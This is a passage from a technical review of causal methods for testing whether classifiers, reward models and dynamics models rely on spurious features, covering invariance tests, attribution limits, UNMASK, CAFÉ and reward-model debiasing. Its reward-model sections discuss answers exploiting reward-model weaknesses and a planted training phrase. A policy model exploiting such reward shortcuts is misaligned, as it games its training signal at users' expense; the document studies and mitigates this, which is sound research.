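A related test conditions on the target instead of the parents. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, developed it for variables such as age or head movement that may distort predictions from brain scans. A correlation between age and the predictions is weak evidence that the model relies on age, because if age is related to the target, any accurate prediction will be related to age too. Spisak's null hypothesis is that the predictions are independent of age given the true value of the target. The test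 reorders the ages using the conditional permutation method of Berrett and colleagues, and doesn't require retraining the model. On models trained with brain connectivity data from 1,865 people, it revealed confounders that earlier work had not reported and showed that standard corrections sometimes failed to remove the bias.

But conditioning on the target is wrong for some causal graphs. Suppose a model predicts Y from its parent X1 alone, and an analyst tests whether the output is independent of X4 given Y. The partial correlation is 0.58, so the test would wrongly flag the model for relying on X4. The correlation remains because Y is an effect of X1 and does not account for the whole link between X1 and X4.

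### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, work out which independence to test. They start from a variable Z that should not affect the prediction, such as the genre of a film when a model predicts a reviewer's rating from the text. Z need not be an input, but it may influence the inputs. Write X(z) for the input that would have occurred if Z had been z and everything else had been the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

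f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

A model can rely on an input and still be counterfactually invariant to it. The definition of reliance holds the other inputs fixed, while counterfactual invariance lets them respond to the change in Z as they would in the world. For example, the X1 model relies on X3 but is counterfactually invariant to it. If X3 rises by 1 in the world, X2 also rises by 1, and the two changes cancel in X2 − X3.

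Nobody can observe how the same review would read if the film were of another genre, so Veitch and colleagues derive independences that an invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data. Which independences apply depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input, and on why Z and the label are associated.

| Causal direction | Source of the association between Z and the label | What invariance implies |
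|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input | a common cause or selection | output independent of Z given the label |
| The input causes the label | a common cause | output independent of Z |
| The input causes the label | selection | output independent of Z given the label |

(The last row also assumes that, without the selection, the part of the input unaffected by Z would be enough to predict the label.)

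The table follows from the rules for blocking paths. In this framework, an invariant predictor can use only W, the part of the input that Z does not affect. A reviewer's rating, which is the label here, shapes the text and so is a cause of W. Every path from W to Z then goes through the label, and conditioning on the label blocks it.

Now suppose the model predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment. The text causes the votes. If a hidden common cause U, such as the type of product, affects both sentiment and votes, the path is W → label ← U → Z. The label is a collider, so W and Z are independent unless the analyst conditions on it. If there is selection instead, both the label and Z affect which reviews are in the dataset. This opens a path from W through the label to Z, and conditioning on the label closes it.

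Enforcing the wrong independence can make a model more sensitive to changes it should ignore. In experiments with Amazon reviews, Veitch and colleagues penalized models during training for violating one of the two independences. They then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews and measured how much the predictions changed. A penalty that matched the causal direction made the models less sensitive to the swaps. When the label caused the text, penalizing any unconditional dependence on sentiment made them more sensitive.

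### Why passing the independence test is not enough

Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that these independences are necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that satisfying them implies nothing about how likely a model is to be invariant or how close it comes.

Their proof uses a Z and an output that are each either 0 or 1. For any one record, there are only four ways in which the output can respond to Z. It can be 0 regardless, be 1 regardless, copy Z, or be the opposite of Z. Compare two populations:

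| Population | Output is 1 when Z = 0 | Output is 1 when Z = 1 | Records whose output would change with Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| half always 0, half always 1 | 50% | 50% | none |
| half copy Z, half reverse it | 50% | 50% | all |

The output is independent of Z in both populations, and no amount of observational data could distinguish them. Mixing them can produce any share, from none to all, of records whose output would change if Z changed, and the data would still look the same. Other variables do not help, because they may be unrelated to both Z and the output, in which case every other independence holds as well. So no set of independences limits how often a change in Z would change the output.

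Fawkes and Evans also show that if all variables are discrete, in almost all causal models an invariant predictor can use only inputs that Z does not affect. The exceptions require exact coincidences, like the cancelling effects that violate faithfulness. If Z affects every input, the only invariant predictor always gives the same answer. Continuous, additive equations allow exceptions such as the cancellation of X3 in X2 − X3. This cancellation requires exactly equal and opposite weights, so a trained model would achieve it only approximately.

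A failed independence test is therefore evidence against invariance, provided the analyst has chosen the right independence. To support a claim that a model is invariant, she has to run the model on altered inputs. Even then, the evidence covers only the alterations she tried.

### Targets whose causes are not among the inputs

When a model recognizes handwritten digits or diagnoses a disease from an image, none of its inputs is a parent of the target, so a model allowed to use only parents would have to give the same answer for every image.

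Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a simple medical case. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose G to find out whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0), but the patient has eaten breakfast. With C for the grams of carbohydrate eaten and U for noise,

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U.

Neither input causes diabetes. Glucose is an effect of the disease, and breakfast is independent of it, so C has the same role as X3 in the worked example. A good model still uses both inputs. It raises the estimated risk when glucose is high and lowers it when breakfast was large, because a large breakfast explains part of the reading. In the diabetes example, C has a standard deviation of 25, so 0.4·C has a standard deviation of 10, the same as the noise U. Subtracting 0.4·C from the reading therefore halves the unwanted variance.

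A test for reliance on non-parents would flag both inputs. A test of counterfactual invariance to breakfast is more useful. A model that uses glucose alone fails this test, because a larger breakfast raises glucose and with it the predicted risk. A model that uses G − 0.4·C passes, because relying on one more non-cause makes it less vulnerable to this irrelevant influence.

For such targets, the analyst has to name the variables that should not matter, such as the scanner or the hospital, and test the model for invariance to each. The causal graph shows which independence to check, but not which variables to name. Veitch and colleagues say that the application determines whether a dependence counts as spurious. Using a film's genre to predict a rating may be reasonable for one purpose but not another.

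### Why attribution scores are weak evidence

Many practitioners look for unwanted reliance with feature attribution, which assigns each input a score for its contribution to a prediction. For images, the scores form a map that highlights the most important pixels. Two widely used methods are Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that input is added to each possible group of the other inputs.

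In the diabetes example, breakfast has negative Shapley values, which a reader could mistake for evidence that carbohydrates protect against diabetes. Martin and Haufe avoid this by treating the other inputs as set by intervention rather than observed, which brings breakfast's score to zero but requires knowing the causal graph. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists popular methods that assign importance to variables like breakfast, which have no association of their own with the target.

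The scores also may not describe how the model behaves near the record being explained. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are "complete", meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this record and its average output over some baseline. If the model has only one input, completeness alone determines the score. For a baseline of 0 and a record with the value 1, the score is f(1) − f(0). If the function rises and then falls back so that f(1) = f(0), the score is zero, however steep the function is at 1. If the function jumps at 0.5 and is flat afterwards, the score is large, although small changes around 1 have no effect.

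*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this argument. It considers methods that are complete and "linear", which means that if a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, no rule based on such scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing at whether a model is sensitive to a feature near a given record. This is a worst-case result, and it does not apply to simple model classes such as linear models. The paper proposes a simpler alternative, which is to change the feature many times and run the model each time.

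Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested attribution in a more practical setting in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. To check whether a model relied on the signal, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the signal's class, and normal if fewer than 10% did so for every signal and class.

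Attribution maps highlighted the tag in models that relied on it. On a scale where 1 means identical images, their similarity to a map showing only the tag was between 0.47 and 0.88, depending on the task and method. But the similarity was between 0.41 and 0.81 for normal models, which did not rely on the tag. The maps did not reliably reveal reliance on blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it. When the inspected images did not contain the spurious signal, the maps did not clearly show that the model relied on it.

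Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model for use. Participants who did not know about the planted signals gave the spurious models a median of 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with none, so they did not clearly reject these models. Among participants told what to look for, only those using a concept-based method rejected the spurious models, with a median of 2. This method measures a model's sensitivity to concepts the user specifies.

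Later studies have had some success with signals that explanations can show. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to the training data of an emotion classifier, and the explanations located them well (an area under the ROC curve of 0.92). But the explanations also gave the cough some importance in a model trained on clean data. This may have been correct, since an unfamiliar sound can affect a model that never learned to use it.

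A map of the regions a model relies on in a test image can't highlight a signal missing from that image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to recognize sheep by a patch planted in the training images, and then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. The paper's method instead traces predictions back to regions of the training images.

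Researchers have also tried to find unknown signals without human inspection. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches an image model for features that strongly influence a class but rarely occur with it in unbiased data, and reports examples for the classes "freight car" and "hummingbird". *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for interpretability methods.

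Attribution is therefore better for suggesting candidates than for confirming them. An analyst who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can add the tag to images and count how many predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to establish which models relied on spurious cues. An easier first check is to look at existing records in which the suspected cue and the true label disagree. *UNMASK* (2026) screens cues in text this way, by testing whether a model predicts the associated label more often when the cue is present.

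### Auditing an input that has been removed

Deleting an input that a model should not use, then retraining, can leave most of that variable's influence in place. In the worked example, deleting X1 gives the X4 model, whose output no longer depends on X1 directly. But if X1 rises by 1 in the world, X4 and Y rise by 1 on average, and X2 rises with Y. The output then rises by 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, compared with 1 for the original model, so the deletion removed only a fifth of X1's total influence.

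Mazhar and Galhotra, in *CAFÉ*, present a method for measuring the influence a variable still has through other inputs after a model stops using it directly. In their example, a lender stops using an applicant's location but keeps the commuting distance, which it calculates from the location. An attribution score for location would be zero, but the predicted risk would still change if the applicant moved.

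CAFÉ needs the model's predictions, a dataset and a graph of which variables the removed feature affects. From the data, it learns an equation for each of the feature's descendants among the inputs. It then does the following for each test record:

1. Set the feature to two different values. The default for a continuous feature is its 10th and 90th percentiles.
2. Recalculate the descendants for each value, keeping the part of each descendant that its parents do not explain. The two versions then represent the same person under different circumstances.
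3. Run the model on both versions and record the difference in its output.

The average absolute difference is the remaining influence. Users can set a tolerance, but Mazhar and Galhotra counted any influence as a failure in their experiments. They resampled the test records 1,000 times and flagged a model if the 5th percentile of the average was above zero. If a deterministic model ignores the feature and all its declared descendants, both versions always give the same output, so CAFÉ cannot flag it by chance.

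CAFÉ was tested on two standard simulated networks with known equations. For each network, it correctly classified all 60 models that still depended on the removed feature and all 15 that did not. Methods that only change the feature's own input, including SHAP and permutation importance, missed this dependence in every model that had been retrained without that input, even though those models retained 84% of the feature's influence on one network and 93% on the other.

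CAFÉ also distinguishes variables that affect a model's prediction from those that can merely be inferred from its internal representation. In an X-ray experiment, the hospital and the scanner's image style were correlated only through a common cause. Another model could predict the hospital from the classifier's internal representation of an image, but CAFÉ correctly found that changing the hospital had no effect on the classifier's prediction.

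CAFÉ can work with coarse causal knowledge. For a census dataset used to predict income, Mazhar and Galhotra gave it only an order of five groups of variables: demographics, education, family status, employment, and finally working hours and capital. In their graph, every variable might affect every later one. CAFÉ flagged all the models retrained without the feature in question. It estimated that 94% of the influence of sex remained after retraining, mainly because another column recorded whether a person was a husband or a wife. CAFÉ still flagged the models when a tenth or a fifth of the graph's arrows were randomly deleted.

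These census results are better evidence that influence remained than of how much remained. Nobody knows the true effects in this dataset, so the 94% figure cannot be checked. The models without influence were guaranteed to pass because they used no variable that came after the removed feature in the assumed order.

False and missing arrows in the graph cause different errors. When Mazhar and Galhotra added a false arrow from the removed feature to an input the model used, CAFÉ wrongly flagged 93% of the models that the feature did not influence on one network and 80% on the other. Missing arrows are more dangerous in principle, because CAFÉ does not test a path that is absent from the graph and so can miss influence through that path. Deleting the feature's most influential arrow caused no misses in their experiments, but only because other paths carried enough influence.

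A tolerance above zero can also hide a model's dependence on a feature. In one simulated case, the feature raised the output by 0.53 through one path and lowered it by 0.50 through another. The net effect of 0.03 was small enough to pass a lenient threshold, although the model depended heavily on both paths and a change to either would have exposed the dependence. CAFÉ can measure the paths separately, but this requires more runs of the model.

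A model can fail this audit without relying on a non-cause. If a variable B affects Y only through X1, a model that uses X1 alone will correctly respond when B changes. CAFÉ would report this as remaining influence of B. Whether that is a fault depends on why someone wanted B removed. For example, a law may forbid a person's sex from influencing a loan decision, even through genuine causes of default.

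## What have these tests found in text classifiers and reward models?

An analyst working with texts or images has to combine words or pixels into variables, such as "the sentence contains a negation", before asking which variables are causes.

### Building variables from pixels

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, define the visual cause of a behaviour, such as a person's response to an image. In their example, images may contain a vertical bar, a horizontal bar or both. A hidden coin flip determines whether there is a vertical bar, and also makes the behaviour more likely. A second coin flip determines whether there is a horizontal bar, which itself makes the behaviour more likely. Both bars predict the behaviour, but drawing a vertical bar on an image doesn't affect the behaviour, because it doesn't change the coin flip. The horizontal bar is the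 visual cause, and Chalupka and colleagues call the vertical bar a spurious correlate.

Suppose the behaviour has a probability of 0.1, plus 0.3 if the image has a horizontal bar, plus 0.5 if the hidden coin shows heads.

| Bars in the image | Probability when someone finds such an image | Probability when someone edits an image to look like this |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| vertical only | 0.6 | 0.35 |
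| horizontal only | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.65 |

The vertical bar predicts better, but only the horizontal bar changes the value in the last column. The visual cause is the variable that groups images by their value in that column.

Chalupka and colleagues prove that images with the same predictive probability almost always have the same effect when an experimenter creates them by editing. The experimenter can therefore group the images with an ordinary classifier and test one from each group. That takes four experiments here, however many images there are. The exceptions are coincidences, like the cancelling effects that violate faithfulness. For example, if the horizontal bar and the coin each added 0.4, an image with only one bar would have a predictive probability of 0.5 whichever bar it was, although only the horizontal bar has an effect.

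The theory assumes that the behaviour comes after the image and does not affect it. A reader's verdict on a text meets this assumption, but a disease that alters an X-ray does not.

### Letting a language model propose the variables

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World*, use a language model to construct the variables. Their method, COAT, starts from texts or images paired with a target, such as product reviews and their ratings, and aims to find the target's Markov blanket. The language model proposes factors that might matter and extracts each factor's value from each review. A causal discovery algorithm keeps the factors that help predict the rating and identifies the reviews that these factors explain poorly. The language model then looks for more factors in those reviews.

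As with tabular data, the blanket doesn't show which of its members are parents. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the arrowheads at the target can be identified only by using a variable outside the blanket, so they extended COAT to look for such variables as well.

COAT can't find a factor that the language model never proposes, and it suffers from measurement error if the model misreads a factor's values.

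### Surface cues in text classifiers

*UNMASK* combines the construction of variables with a test of whether a trained model relies on them. Its main experiments concern natural language inference, with three possible labels for a pair of sentences: entailment (the second follows from the first), contradiction and neutral. The models are BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models trained here on a dataset called MNLI. The procedure has four stages:

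1. **Definitions.** GPT-4o reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task does not logically require. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. Of 625 candidates, 172 remained after the removal of duplicates and faulty code.
2. **Replication.** The code runs on 5,000 labelled examples. A feature must be associated with a label in 70% of them, with the false discovery rate held at 5%, and again in the other 30%. The procedure then selects ten of the features that pass.
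3. **Counter-examples.** The model must predict the associated label more often for examples that have the feature but a different correct label than for examples without the feature.
4. **Edits.** GPT-4o removes the feature with a minimal edit that should keep the relation between the sentences. The code checks that the feature is gone, and another language model checks that the label still applies. The feature counts as used if its removal lowers the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the change is significant at the 1% level.

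All ten features passed the counter-example stage for both models. The edits confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and they confirmed the same features in each of three training runs per model. The table shows five of the ten. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the feature.

| Feature | Associated label | Odds ratio in the data | Drop in BERT's probability (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
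|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 | yes | yes |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 | yes | yes |
| The second sentence contains a negation | contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 | yes | yes |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 | not confirmed | not confirmed |

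A strong correlation in the data doesn't mean a model uses it. Shared words have the largest effect on BERT but one of the smaller odds ratios. RoBERTa learned from the same data as BERT, yet RoBERTa's probabilities changed by less than 3 points for three features that BERT uses.

The last row is weaker evidence of this gap than it seems. *UNMASK* treats the feature as one the models ignore, but the test had only 27 pairs of texts and 34% power. The estimated drop of 7.4 points is larger than the drop for some confirmed features, so BERT may well use this one too.

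For sentiment, the edits confirmed no features. In two collections of film reviews, words such as "terrible" and "superb" were strongly associated with the label, with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of these features occurred often enough to test, and removing them changed BERT's probability by less than 1 point on average. BERT may still rely on such words, because the edits had to preserve the sentiment. They replaced one negative expression with another, and BERT could evidently detect the sentiment from either.

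The confirmed features can also help correct a model. HANS is a test set of sentence pairs that share most of their words even when the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. BERT scored 52.4% on it, barely better than guessing. The most successful correction trained BERT alongside a simple model that used only the confirmed features, so that learning them did less to reduce BERT's training loss. This raised BERT's score by 12.6 points, to 65.0%, and kept its accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples within 1.2 points of the original. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points. By contrast, erasing the same features from BERT's internal representation lowered its accuracy on ordinary examples by about 15 points.

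### Measuring what a reward model rewards

A reward model is trained on pairs of answers in which people marked the better one, and then scores a language model's answers. Developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores, so if the reward model relies on length, the language model learns to write long answers.

*UNMASK* also searched for surface cues in RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers. Length and formatting were associated with which answer was preferred in several parts of the collection. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal had an odds ratio of 161. The search involved no reward model, so it found cues that a model could learn but did not test whether any model had learned them.

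To estimate how an attribute such as length affects a reward model's scores, researchers have a language model rewrite each answer so that only that attribute changes, then average the difference in score over many answers. Comparing scores for existing long and short answers wouldn't isolate the effect of length, because longer answers may also contain more information.

The rewriting can have side effects. *RATE* (2024) addresses them by rewriting each answer twice, the second time to reverse the change, and comparing the two rewrites. Suppose adding an attribute raises the score by 1, but the rewriter also corrects spelling mistakes, which adds another 0.5. The first rewrite then scores 1.5 more than the original. The second removes the attribute but keeps the corrections, so it scores 0.5 more than the original. The difference between the two rewrites is 1, the attribute's correct effect.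 The method cannot remove a side effect that the second rewrite also reverses, such as new facts that the rewriter adds when it lengthens an answer and deletes when it shortens it again.

These methods need an attribute to test. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose attributes. Given two answers to the same question and the reward model's ranking of them, the language model describes behaviours that might explain the ranking, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context". A rewriter then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

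They tested this on three reward models, with 300 pairs of answers and three proposals per pair.

| Source of the proposals | Share that passed in both directions |
|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 19–23% |
| GPT-4o | 35–38% |
| RewardExplainer, after training on the test results | 38–48% |

If the edits raised or lowered scores at random, at most about a quarter of the proposals would pass. The trained explainer does clearly better than chance, but more than half of its proposals still fail. So a plausible description of why a reward model prefers an answer is weak evidence until someone has tested it.

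### When a rewrite changes several attributes

The main weakness of these experiments is that a rewrite may change more than the intended attribute. In one example from He, Wu and colleagues, the question is "Why can cattle fly?" The original answer is muddled, referring to cattle's "wings or the ability to fly" before saying that they cannot naturally fly. To make the answer more direct, the rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the beginning, and the reward model's score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But the edit also made the answer more accurate, so the increase doesn't show that directness raises the score.

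To check their edits, He, Wu and colleagues had two language models rate the rewrites of 50 pairs from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged 9.2 to 9.6, compared with 1.8 to 4.2 for random edits. These ratings show that the rewriter mostly followed its instructions. They are weaker evidence that nothing else changed, because one of the two judges was the model that wrote the edits.

The human check in *UNMASK* is stronger, though it relied on a single reviewer. Of the 100 accepted edits the reviewer examined, 98 had removed the feature and 94 had kept the correct label. For natural language inference, 45 of 50 edits had kept the correct label. The other five were borderline, with slight shifts in meaning such as from "never" to "rarely".

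If even 10% of the edits changed the correct label, a model that judged every pair perfectly would lower its probability for the old label by about 10 points on average. The drops for BERT's confirmed features were between 7 and 15 points, so changed labels could account for a large part of them. RoBERTa's results are evidence against this explanation for three of the features, because the same edits barely changed its probabilities.

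When a text contained several of the selected features, the rewriter removed them all at once, so the measured drop is an upper bound on the effect of each. For a second task, detecting toxic comments, *UNMASK* repeated the test with edits that removed only one feature at a time. BERT then passed for nine of the ten features instead of all ten.

In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit answers with fixed rules instead of a language model. The rules remove headings, bullet points, filler phrases and repeated sentences. An edit is accepted only if at least 55% of the words overlap with the original. The threshold is 75% for code and 85% for mathematics, where all numbers must also stay the same. These checks prevent large changes but can miss small ones that alter the meaning, since deleting the word "not" would hardly change the overlap. Liu, Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their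 edits can sometimes remove useful information.

### Training reward models to rely less on surface features

Several studies change how the reward model learns, rather than only measuring what it relies on. Their results show whether the new training helps, which is a different question from whether a particular model relies on a particular attribute.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that adds two kinds of examples to a reward model's training data. For the first kind, a language model names attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues recognize that other attributes may change too, since a clearer answer may also be longer. To compensate,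 the second kind of example attaches the same two answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is relevant to that question, so the reward model learns that the remaining differences, including length, should not affect the score. Paraphrases, a more obvious source of ties, can accidentally change the content.

DynaCF builds a test of reliance into the training. Write m for the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. For each training pair, DynaCF edits the preferred answer's surface features and calculates

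s = (average absolute change in m) + μ · (share of edits after which the rejected answer wins),

where μ sets the importance of the second term. The pair then gets a weight of 1 − s, or 0.1 if that is larger. Pairs whose ranking depends on formatting or filler therefore contribute less to what the model learns.

The reward model did best when Liu, Miao and colleagues updated the weights from this test throughout training. When they calculated the weights only once, before training, the model did worse than with no weights. A model's reliance on surface features changes as it learns, so a test result for one version may not apply to a later one.

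*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, which splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part that determines the score and a "non-causal" part. During training, a second predictor is trained to infer people's preferences from the non-causal part, and the model is trained to prevent this.

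This goal alone does not keep shortcuts out of the score. If length predicts preferences in the training data, removing predictive information from the non-causal part could push length into the causal part. CausalRM also limits how much information the causal part can hold, which may counteract this, but that has to be tested experimentally.

Yang and colleagues ran a suitable test by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the standard reward model and 1.7 points for CausalRM. For a method that limits information without splitting the representation, accuracy fell by 4.0 points, so limiting information probably accounts for much of CausalRM's benefit.

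They also report that CausalRM's average score is almost the same for short and long answers to mathematical problems. This is weaker evidence because they did not change the length of any answer.

The table compares each method with standard training on a test of resistance to surface features. The tests and base models differ, so the rows can't be compared with each other. RewardExplainer appears because He, Wu and colleagues also used its proposals to create new training data.

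| Method | Test | Standard training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crome | meaning-preserving changes to questions and answers (reWordBench) | 60.0% | 67.9% |
| DynaCF, 4 billion parameters | the worse answer has the more elaborate style (RM-Bench Hard) | 41.3% | 50.0% |
| DynaCF, 8 billion parameters | the same | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| CausalRM | planted phrase | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| RewardExplainer | answers that exploit known weaknesses (RewardHackBench) | 70.2% | 77.8% |

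These methods all help, but much of the problem remains. When style and quality conflicted, the smaller DynaCF model went from worse than guessing between two answers, which would give 50% accuracy, to no better than guessing. In the main experiments with Crome, accuracy still fell by 19.8% between an ordinary benchmark and its altered version, compared with 21.5% for an earlier method.

Part of the gain can also come from having more data. When He, Wu and colleagues gave the reward model in the last row the same amount of ordinary preference data instead of the targeted data, its score rose to 74.8%, which was more than half of the improvement from the targeted data. For another reward model, the targeted data raised the score from 76.9% to 78.0%, and ordinary data raised it to 77.6%.

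### Who decides which attributes are causes?

Of these methods, only COAT recovers the target's causes from data. In *UNMASK* and Crome, a language model selects the attributes that matter. He, Wu and colleagues use a language model to pick out the behaviours that look unrelated to quality, and DynaCF's rules reflect its developers' judgement. CausalRM does not use named attributes, but the part it labels "causal" is only assumed to be so.

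These judgements are often but not always reasonable. In the toxic comments in *UNMASK*, insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect. Removing them lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 67 points. An insult is a plausible reason for a reader to call a comment toxic, so BERT's strong reliance on insults is hardly spurious. He, Wu and colleagues also list precise statements of uncertainty among the behaviours that may exploit a reward model, although such statements can be useful to a reader.

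For human preferences, researchers could test what the causes are instead of assuming them. A preference comes after the answer, as the theory of visual causes requires, and people can read edited answers just as a reward model can. Researchers could, for example, lengthen answers without adding content. If the reward model's scores rise but people's choices stay the same, the model relies on something that doesn't cause the preferences. If people also start to prefer the longer answers, length is a cause of their preferences, and a model that learned this has learned them correctly. Developers may still not want long answers, but then the problem is the choice of these preferences as the target, and removing spurious dependences from the model won't fix it.

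## How does the method apply to policies and models of an environment?

Data recorded over time can show the direction of many causal links that data from a single moment cannot, because causes come before their effects. For example, a robot's log lists the positions of nearby objects and the robot's action at each time step. Developers train two kinds of model on such logs. A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action, so that the robot can compare plans before acting. A policy chooses the action. The target for a policy that learns by imitating an expert is the expert's action, and the policy's inputs may include variables that the expert ignored.

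### One test per pair of variables

For a dynamics model, each next-step variable is a target, and the candidate parents are the current variables and the action. None of these candidates can be an effect of the target, so its Markov blanket contains only its parents. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2024), in *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments*, prove that a candidate is a parent exactly if it is dependent on the target given all the other candidates. The rule needs three assumptions:

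- Full observation: the candidates include everything in the current state that affects the next one.
- Independent transitions: given the current state and the action, the next-step variables are independent of each other.
- Faithfulness.

As with any Markov blanket, conditioning on the target's other parents blocks every path except a direct arrow. One test per pair is therefore enough, whereas the PC algorithm has to search for a separating set.

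The test can still miss the action if the robot always does the same thing in the same state. The state then determines the action, so the action adds no information, even if it affects what happens next. To avoid this, the robot has to vary its actions while collecting data.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, call their version of this method CDL. Its test uses conditional mutual information (CMI), which measures how much a candidate Xᵢ improves the prediction:

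CMI = E[log p(target | all candidates) − log p(target | all candidates except Xᵢ)].

CDL draws an arrow if the CMI reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose that a robot pushes a block at position B with action A, and that a marker M follows the block one step behind:

B′ := B/2 + A + N
M′ := B + V

B′ and M′ are the next-step values. A, N and V are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variances 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which gives B a steady variance of 1. The marker is a distractor. Its correlation with B′ is 0.22 because both depend on the block's earlier position, but moving the marker would not move the block. For Gaussian variables, the CMI is half the logarithm of the error variance without the candidate divided by the error variance with it.

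| Candidate left out | Error variance for B′ | CMI |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | |
| B | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| A | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| M | 0.25 | 0 |

CDL would draw arrows to B′ from B and A but not from M. The threshold also limits which parents CDL can find. In a linear Gaussian system, a threshold of 0.01, which Wang, Xiao and colleagues used in one simulation, would make CDL miss any parent with a partial correlation below about 0.14.

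CDL trains one network per target, because training a separate model for every pair would be slow. The network converts each candidate into a list of features and keeps only the largest value of each feature across candidates. Setting a candidate's features to minus infinity removes it from the comparison, so the same network can predict with or without that candidate.

The amount of computation still grows with roughly the cube of the number of variables. Yu and colleagues reduce it by assuming that objects of the same class behave alike and have interchangeable effects on other objects. In one of their examples, two marines fight three zerglings in the video game StarCraft, and each has a health, a position and an action. There are 150 possible arrows but only 36 kinds, such as the one from a zergling's position to a marine's health. One test per kind is enough, and the number of kinds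 stays at 36 in a larger battle.

### Testing a learned dynamics model

An analyst who knows the parents can set the other inputs to unusual values and check whether the predictions get worse. In the example, a linear model trained on 100 records with all three inputs would typically give M a weight about 0.05 away from zero. This hardly matters while M stays in its usual range, where its standard deviation is 1.1, so an ordinary held-out test would not reveal it. But if M is set to 20, the prediction typically shifts by about 1, and the mean squared error rises from about 0.25 to about 1.25.

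Wang, Xiao and colleagues ran this test in two simulations, one with ten objects that affect each other's colours and one with a robot arm, three objects and three randomly moving markers. They moved the coloured objects or the markers to positions that had not occurred in training, then measured how accurately the models predicted the other variables. On familiar states, CDL and the "dense" models, which use every input, were about equally accurate. On the altered states, the dense models' accuracy fell by 60% to 90% in some of the more complex cases, while CDL's stayed about the same.

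This result does not show that CDL's graph was correct, because moving the markers can expose only false arrows that start at a marker. In the robot simulation, CDL classified 90.2% of 552 possible arrows correctly, leaving about 54 errors. The method has no advantage if everything affects everything else. Wang, Xiao and colleagues give the example of a small grid where heavy objects push light ones, but light ones can block heavy ones at the edge, so every object's position depends on all the others.

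In an earlier experiment, Tomar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed inputs instead of altering them. In *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained models to predict the knee joint of a simulated humanoid. Masking the inputs that were probably unrelated to the knee lowered the error three and five steps ahead, while masking inputs that were probably useful gave the highest error. They trained a new model for each case, so the experiment shows that surplus inputs interfered with learning, but does not show how a given model responds to them. They chose which inputs to mask by judgement rather than by a causal search.

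When the dynamics are linear, Tomar and colleagues suggest using invariant causal prediction to find the parents. Each policy the robot has followed counts as an environment, because a new policy changes which states and actions occur but not how the next state depends on them.

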